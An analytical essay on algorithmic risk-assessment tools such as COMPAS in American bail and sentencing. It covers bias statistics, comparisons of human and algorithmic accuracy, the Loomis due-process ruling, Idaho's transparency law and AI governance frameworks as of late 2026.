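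In Broward County, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three false positives for every four false negatives among white defendants. Its errors were therefore more often lenient for white defendants than for Black defendants. The difference in arrest rates explains part of this gap, so Hellman's caution about proof seems right.

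The arrest rates may also partly reflect uneven policing, the worry Forrest raised in her earlier article. If so, Northpointe's near-equal predictive values are less reassuring, because they are calculated from the same arrests.

Some legal scholars think the problem lies in prediction itself, not just in arrest data, because any forecast uses the past as a guide to the future. Where one group has had worse schools, fewer jobs and more police attention, even an accurate forecast will reproduce the effects, and so will a judge who relies on criminal records. Removing race from the inputs won't help much, since the other inputs reflect the same history.

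### Are people any better?

Henderson complains that critics compare algorithms with an ideal. He wants an "apples to apples" comparison with the biased and illogical human beings courts would otherwise rely on. Forrest does not know how accurate her own predictions were, and Rakoff concedes that nobody knows whether judges in general do better than the tools.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with human judgement, using members of the public instead of judges. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, giving age, sex and criminal history but not race. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS on the same cases. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did equally well. Although the participants were not told anyone's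 race, their false positive rate was also higher for Black defendants (37 per cent) than for white ones (27 per cent).

The developer, equivant, raised some reasonable objections in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It said that the COMPAS risk score uses six inputs, and that most of the 137 Dressel and Farid had mentioned assess a person's needs. It added that a crowd has a known advantage over an individual. That matters because a defendant normally faces one judge, and the volunteers were less accurate individually than as a group. The company also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their two-input formula on the same data, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

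Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each case whether they had been right, so people could learn as they went along. When Lin, Jung and colleagues removed that feedback, the algorithms were clearly more accurate than people. The algorithms also did better on three other datasets, and when both they and the people had more information about each defendant. Judges rarely get prompt feedback and usually have a lot of information about a defendant, so these later experiments resemble a courtroom more closely. They weaken Rakoff's use of the original study as strong evidence that people can match the tools.

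Fry describes in *Can an algorithm deliver justice?* how the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with real judges. They had the records of everyone arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including about 750,000 people who had bail hearings. No algorithm had influenced those decisions. Nobody could see what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and asked which of them the algorithm would have detained to match the stricter judges.

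They estimated that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25 per cent without detaining more people, or detained up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missing a court date, the only risk New York law told judges to consider. The results are impressive, but they come from a simulation in which every judge follows the algorithm.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of giving judges advice they were free to ignore. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risks that an arrestee will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. At the first hearing the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return. The judge saw the assessment in only some cases, chosen at random.

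Early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) showed that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated risky. The tool's recommendations also seemed needlessly severe unless a county gave great weight to preventing new crimes and missed hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) later found that seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have made them worse.

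The New York and Dane County results are compatible, because the first concerns an algorithm that researchers built for one city's data and the second a simple, ready-made tool used by a judge who knew more about each case. The Dane County result is more relevant to Forrest's argument because she is writing about the tools courts actually have. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, similarly warns that a tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions. It finds that current tools do have predictive power, but that there is less evidence for it than people sometimes assume.

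Most specialists still prefer a tool to unaided judgement. Severson cites a 2025 study that found the tools more accurate and less biased on balance. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* calls the usual claim oversimplified and too optimistic. It notes that psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness were discredited in the 1970s and 1980s because they produced too many false positives. COMPAS may have the same problem, since four out of five of its violence warnings in Broward County were wrong.

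### Predictions by language models

So far, newer artificial intelligence has not made predictions much more accurate or fair. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, report that Mallari and colleagues found that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generally predicted recidivism less well than traditional models and people did. Instructions meant to reduce the language models' bias sometimes had unintended effects. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions added nothing to the ordinary facts about a group of defendants. But this was a hard test, because even the defendants' criminal histories did not predict reoffending in those data.

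Language models may be more useful for reading material that older tools ignore. In *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), a language model analysis of what inmates wrote to one another in a low-security facility helped predict who would reoffend. The facility had little other useful information. Such a tool would also turn a prisoner's private remarks into evidence about his future, and Forrest would be unlikely to consider that fairer.

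Designers can also ask a language model to write the prediction software. Zhang and Coston tested how 11 models handled a problem found in courts, child welfare and medicine, where earlier decisions have altered the recorded outcomes. For example, families who received help may look low risk because the help worked. In the child-welfare task, when the instructions gave no hint of this problem, the older models never corrected for it and the newest did so in only 23 per cent of their answers. When the researchers specified the target and the method, nearly all the answers were right. A court that buys such a tool would need to know what instructions its designer gave the model.

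## What does due process require of a secret score, and what does Forrest propose?

Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes a person's life, liberty or property. Forrest complains that a defendant can't contest a risk score without knowing which facts went into it, how much each one counted and which past cases the designer used. She calls a tool that doesn't disclose these things a "black box". COMPAS comes with a long user's guide, but Rakoff, in The New York Review of Books, quotes her as saying that it "does not disclose what machine learning it is based on", or the exact inputs, weights and data.

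Suppose a defendant's file records five returns to custody while on parole, each for a missed appointment, and he wants to argue that missed appointments are poor evidence of future crime. If the tool's scoring table is published, he can see that the returns gave him four of his nine points and that "high risk" starts at eight, so his label depends on them. If the table is secret, he can still correct a wrong number in his file, but he can't tell whether the returns made any difference to his label.

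### The Loomis case

The best-known American ruling on this complaint is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

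The judge then received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment rated Loomis high on all three scales: pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence.

At the hearing the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk tools. When Rakoff quotes this passage he leaves out the crime and the history, which makes the score look like the judge's only reason. The judge also believed the prosecutors' account of the shooting and treated it as a serious aggravating factor.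 He gave Loomis six years in prison and five more under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court using COMPAS doesn't know how the tool compares a defendant with other people, or whether those people live in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request and said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score.

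Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs the inputs. On appeal, Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from checking whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which US Supreme Court justices found that Florida had denied a man due process by sentencing him to death partly on information he had no chance to deny or explain. Loomis said he was in much the same position.

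The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because Loomis had seen the same copy of the assessment as the judge. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected any mistakes in it, or argued that other facts showed the score was wrong.

Forrest summarises the case a little unfairly in *Could Machines Do Criminal Justice Better?*. She writes that the court relied on the judge having made the final decision and on a pamphlet that described the inputs and, in general terms, the testing, but she doesn't mention the 21 answers. Those answers meet only part of her complaint, because Loomis could check the facts but not what the software did with them. Rakoff is right about the weights when he calls the court's reasoning "a complete non sequitur".

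Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He believed that the software counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The software's secrecy hampered both sides in this dispute, and the court could not settle which account was true. The court still held that using sex made the scores more accurate and did not violate due process.

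Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. She thought her colleagues were wrong to refuse Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, because "the court needed all the help it could get."

### What judges may do with a score

Loomis's remaining argument was that COMPAS describes groups, while Wisconsin entitles each defendant to an individual sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS describes groups, and cited the state corrections department's statement that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But it concluded that a sentence could still be individual as long as the score was one factor among several and the judge was free to disagree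 with it.

The court therefore upheld the sentence but restricted how judges use COMPAS. They may consider a score when they look for low-risk people to divert from prison, ask whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or set the conditions of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision is safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

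- the company has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

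These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that a man can't safely be supervised in the community will usually send him to prison, so the permitted question and the forbidden one are almost the same. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Rakoff calls the court's compromise "camouflage" and expects a judge who sees a high score to give it substantial weight, whatever she writes afterwards.

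Requiring independent reasons creates another problem. The score is unnecessary if the other reasons are enough to justify the sentence, but otherwise it decides the case, which the court forbids. The court avoided this problem in Loomis's case by finding that the judge had given the score "little or no weight".

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, predicts that the warnings will have little effect. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about race doesn't learn how serious those questions are, and she can't work out how far to discount the score without knowing how it is calculated. People also tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it, even when it is weak evidence. The comment suggests that courts should exclude tools whose makers keep the method secret, or use them less until there are more studies.

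The Dane County trial gives some reason to doubt the point about anchoring, since the judge there made much the same bail decisions with the tool's advice as without it. But a judge who ignores the advice doesn't benefit from it either, and the trial doesn't address the complaint about secrecy.

### Expert evidence and the duty to give reasons

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test, which federal courts and many state courts apply to expert evidence at trial. Under Daubert, the judge asks whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and how widely specialists accept it. Some states use the older Frye test, under which the judge mainly asks whether specialists generally accept the method. The Wisconsin court did not consider Loomis's argument because the rules of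 evidence do not apply at sentencing.

Rakoff doubts that COMPAS would pass either test. Its design draws on five sociological theories of crime, several of which contradict one another, and outsiders can't tell which of them shaped the formula. But he points out that current law doesn't require either test when a judge sets bail or passes sentence. Prosecutors must therefore meet a higher standard for expert evidence of a defendant's guilt than for software that predicts his future behaviour, although either may lead to years in prison.

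The looser rules help defendants in some ways, for example by letting them submit letters from relatives and employers. A court could keep accepting those letters and still test statistical tools. COMPAS might do better on error than Rakoff expects, because researchers have measured its mistakes several times. But a court would probably reject testimony from a witness who refused to explain how the method worked.

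The book's Chilean reviewer argues that reasoned judgments are central to due process because a defendant who receives a decision without reasons can't properly defend himself against it. He also can't check whether the judge considered all the relevant evidence and arguments, or follow the logic from them to the result.

A score of eight out of ten gives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. A judge who predicts without a tool may be no more accurate, but she has to give a reason, such as "you were arrested four times while on probation", which the defendant can dispute and an appeal court can review. Abrahamson wanted judges who use a tool to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would be an improvement, although a judge still couldn't explain how the tool weighs each factor while the weights are secret.

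According to Rakoff, Northpointe keeps the design of COMPAS secret for competitive reasons. That is a weak excuse for withholding it from a defendant, particularly since a formula using only age and past convictions predicted about as well. A state that wanted an open tool could build a simple one itself.

### What Forrest wants instead

Forrest first demands openness about how the scoring tool is designed. In her article, she expects defendants to bring "increasingly sophisticated challenges", asking why the designer chose some inputs over others and whether the weights should change with a defendant's region, sex or age. Courts can hear such challenges properly only if the designer has to answer these questions.

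Her second demand, for a complete redesign, is more ambitious. According to the Chilean reviewer, she accepts that courts will keep using such tools but wants designers to start over rather than patch them. She also wants the new tools to follow Rawls's justice as fairness, according to a law librarians' journal.

Neither her article nor these reviews explain how a designer would do that. A few changes would fit her aim, although a designer can't enter Rawls's theory into a formula as another input.

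A designer could leave out facts that the defendant did not choose, such as a parent's time in prison, and count mainly his own conduct. The success of the two-input formula suggests that this can be done without losing much accuracy. Age would be difficult to handle, because it predicts reoffending well but nobody chooses it.

Legislators could also require a high probability of serious harm before a judge may detain anyone based on a prediction. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows detention of a person who is a danger to others without defining how probable the danger must be (Huq 2021, *Just Algorithms*). COMPAS's violence warnings in Broward County would fall far short of a 90 per cent minimum, because most of them were wrong.

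A third possibility is to let scores count only in a defendant's favour, as grounds for release, a shorter term or more help. The first use the Wisconsin court approved, diverting low-risk people from prison, is already close to this. The problem of the two burglars would remain, since only the man with the low score would go home.

Most of these changes are rules for courts and legislatures, and only the choice of inputs concerns the software. If Forrest objects to detaining anyone based on other people's records, no statistical tool can fully answer that objection.

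### Use them more, or stop?

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants courts to rely more on the tools so that fewer people go to prison. In his 2021 book *Just Algorithms*, which Huq reviews, Slobogin proposes that the range of sentences again depend on what the offender deserves, and that a parole board guided by a tool decide when within that range to release him. He would also restrict prosecutors' power to shape sentences through plea bargaining.

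Like Forrest, he criticises COMPAS for counting any arrest as reoffending, even one for a misdemeanour, when many misdemeanours are non-violent crimes of poverty. But he would not let officials override a tool's result, because their changes usually make the predictions worse. That conflicts with the Loomis ruling, in which the court defended COMPAS partly because judges can disagree with it. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about one case in ten. The Dane County results also count against a general ban on overrides, since following the county's tool alone would have made bail decisions worse.

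Huq doubts that better predictions will do much to reduce imprisonment. When Kentucky introduced risk-assessment tools for bail, the share of people released barely rose, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Slobogin would make the tools mandatory, but Huq is not sure this would have changed the result. He also thinks police and prison unions would resist, and that Slobogin's suggestion of adjusting the tools by race would raise constitutional problems. Slobogin does say who would use the tools and for what purpose, which is more detail than the accounts of Forrest's redesign give.

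In *A Line in the Sand*, a 2025 paper for the Center for Justice Innovation, Adler, Antoine and Varshney call for a moratorium on any use of artificial intelligence in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. This would allow time to assess the technology and decide whether some uses should ever go ahead. Courts could not use AI to decide whether to detain or release someone, but case managers could still use it to summarise notes or find someone housing.

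The paper describes pretrial risk-assessment tools as an "earlier technology", so it is unclear whether the moratorium would cover a fixed table of points. If it did not, most of the tools that Forrest criticises might stay in use. Adler and colleagues also suggest a courtroom tool that estimates the harm prison could do to a particular defendant, so that a judge would have a number for that harm as well as one for the danger to everyone else. That seems close to the spirit of what Forrest wants, though she does not ask for a moratorium.

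### Law and practice in late 2026

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, according to CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017), so it has not ruled on his argument. Rakoff writes that other courts have since let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing, and that several have upheld the scores' secrecy, but he does not name those courts. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, presents the Wisconsin ruling as approval for the tool in its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, while quoting the condition that judges use it properly.

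Idaho has come closest to giving Forrest the openness she asked for. In 2019 it became the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The Idaho Code lets the public inspect all the documents and data that a builder used to create or validate a tool. A defendant may review every calculation behind his score, and the builder can't invoke trade secrecy to stop him. The man with the five missed appointments could make his argument in Idaho, at least at a bail hearing.

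A defendant could not use the same law at sentencing, so it would not have helped Loomis. The definition in the Idaho Code's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* covers only tools that make recommendations about bail or conditions of release. The law's sponsor, Greg Chaney, was concerned about sentencing too. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he called it "quite frightening" that a model could recommend a particular bail or sentence while its maker kept the method secret.

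Idaho also dropped a test for bias. The original bill, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019), defined a tool as "free of bias" if formal testing had shown that it predicted equally well for people inside and outside protected classes. That test might not have caught the problem in Broward County, where COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at similar rates but made different kinds of mistakes. The final law lets outsiders look for bias but doesn't require builders to remove it.

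National guidance now goes further than Idaho's law but isn't binding. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) comes from a task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. It advises agencies to reject any system that impairs a person's right to contest a decision, unless they can fix the problem. It rates tools that influence bail, sentencing or parole as a substantial risk. It says agencies that use these tools should have independent experts test them and publish the results, and should reassess them every year. It also says defendants should be able to challenge the decision and get "meaningful information" about how the tool affected their case.

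Much of this matches Forrest's first demand, though "meaningful information" could mean much less than the full weights and data. The framework also asks agencies to consider alternatives before buying anything, but it does not propose rebuilding the tools around Rawls's theory. In September the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applied the framework to three hypothetical uses, including software that assigns prisoners to security levels.

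The European Union's AI Act is binding and bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of the person or on personality traits. It permits some other tools for assessing the risk of reoffending but classes them as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements address some of Forrest's complaints about data and standards, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

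Agencies may struggle to apply even good rules. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that courts, probation offices and thousands of under-resourced police departments lack the expertise to evaluate these tools, while vendors market them directly to the people who would use them. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that people often discuss and govern very different systems as though they were one technology. Henderson makes a similar complaint about Forrest's book.

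Michigan began testing a new prisoner classification system in selected men's prisons this December (Daily Press, *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence*, 2026). The state developed it with Recidiviz, a non-profit where Julia Dressel has worked, to predict which prisoners will be violent. A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move around and whether he can take some courses. Officials expect the predictions to be about 30 per cent more accurate but did not explain how they got that figure (Cartwright, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, 2026). Their announcement also left out which facts the system uses, whether staff can override it and how the state will check it for bias.
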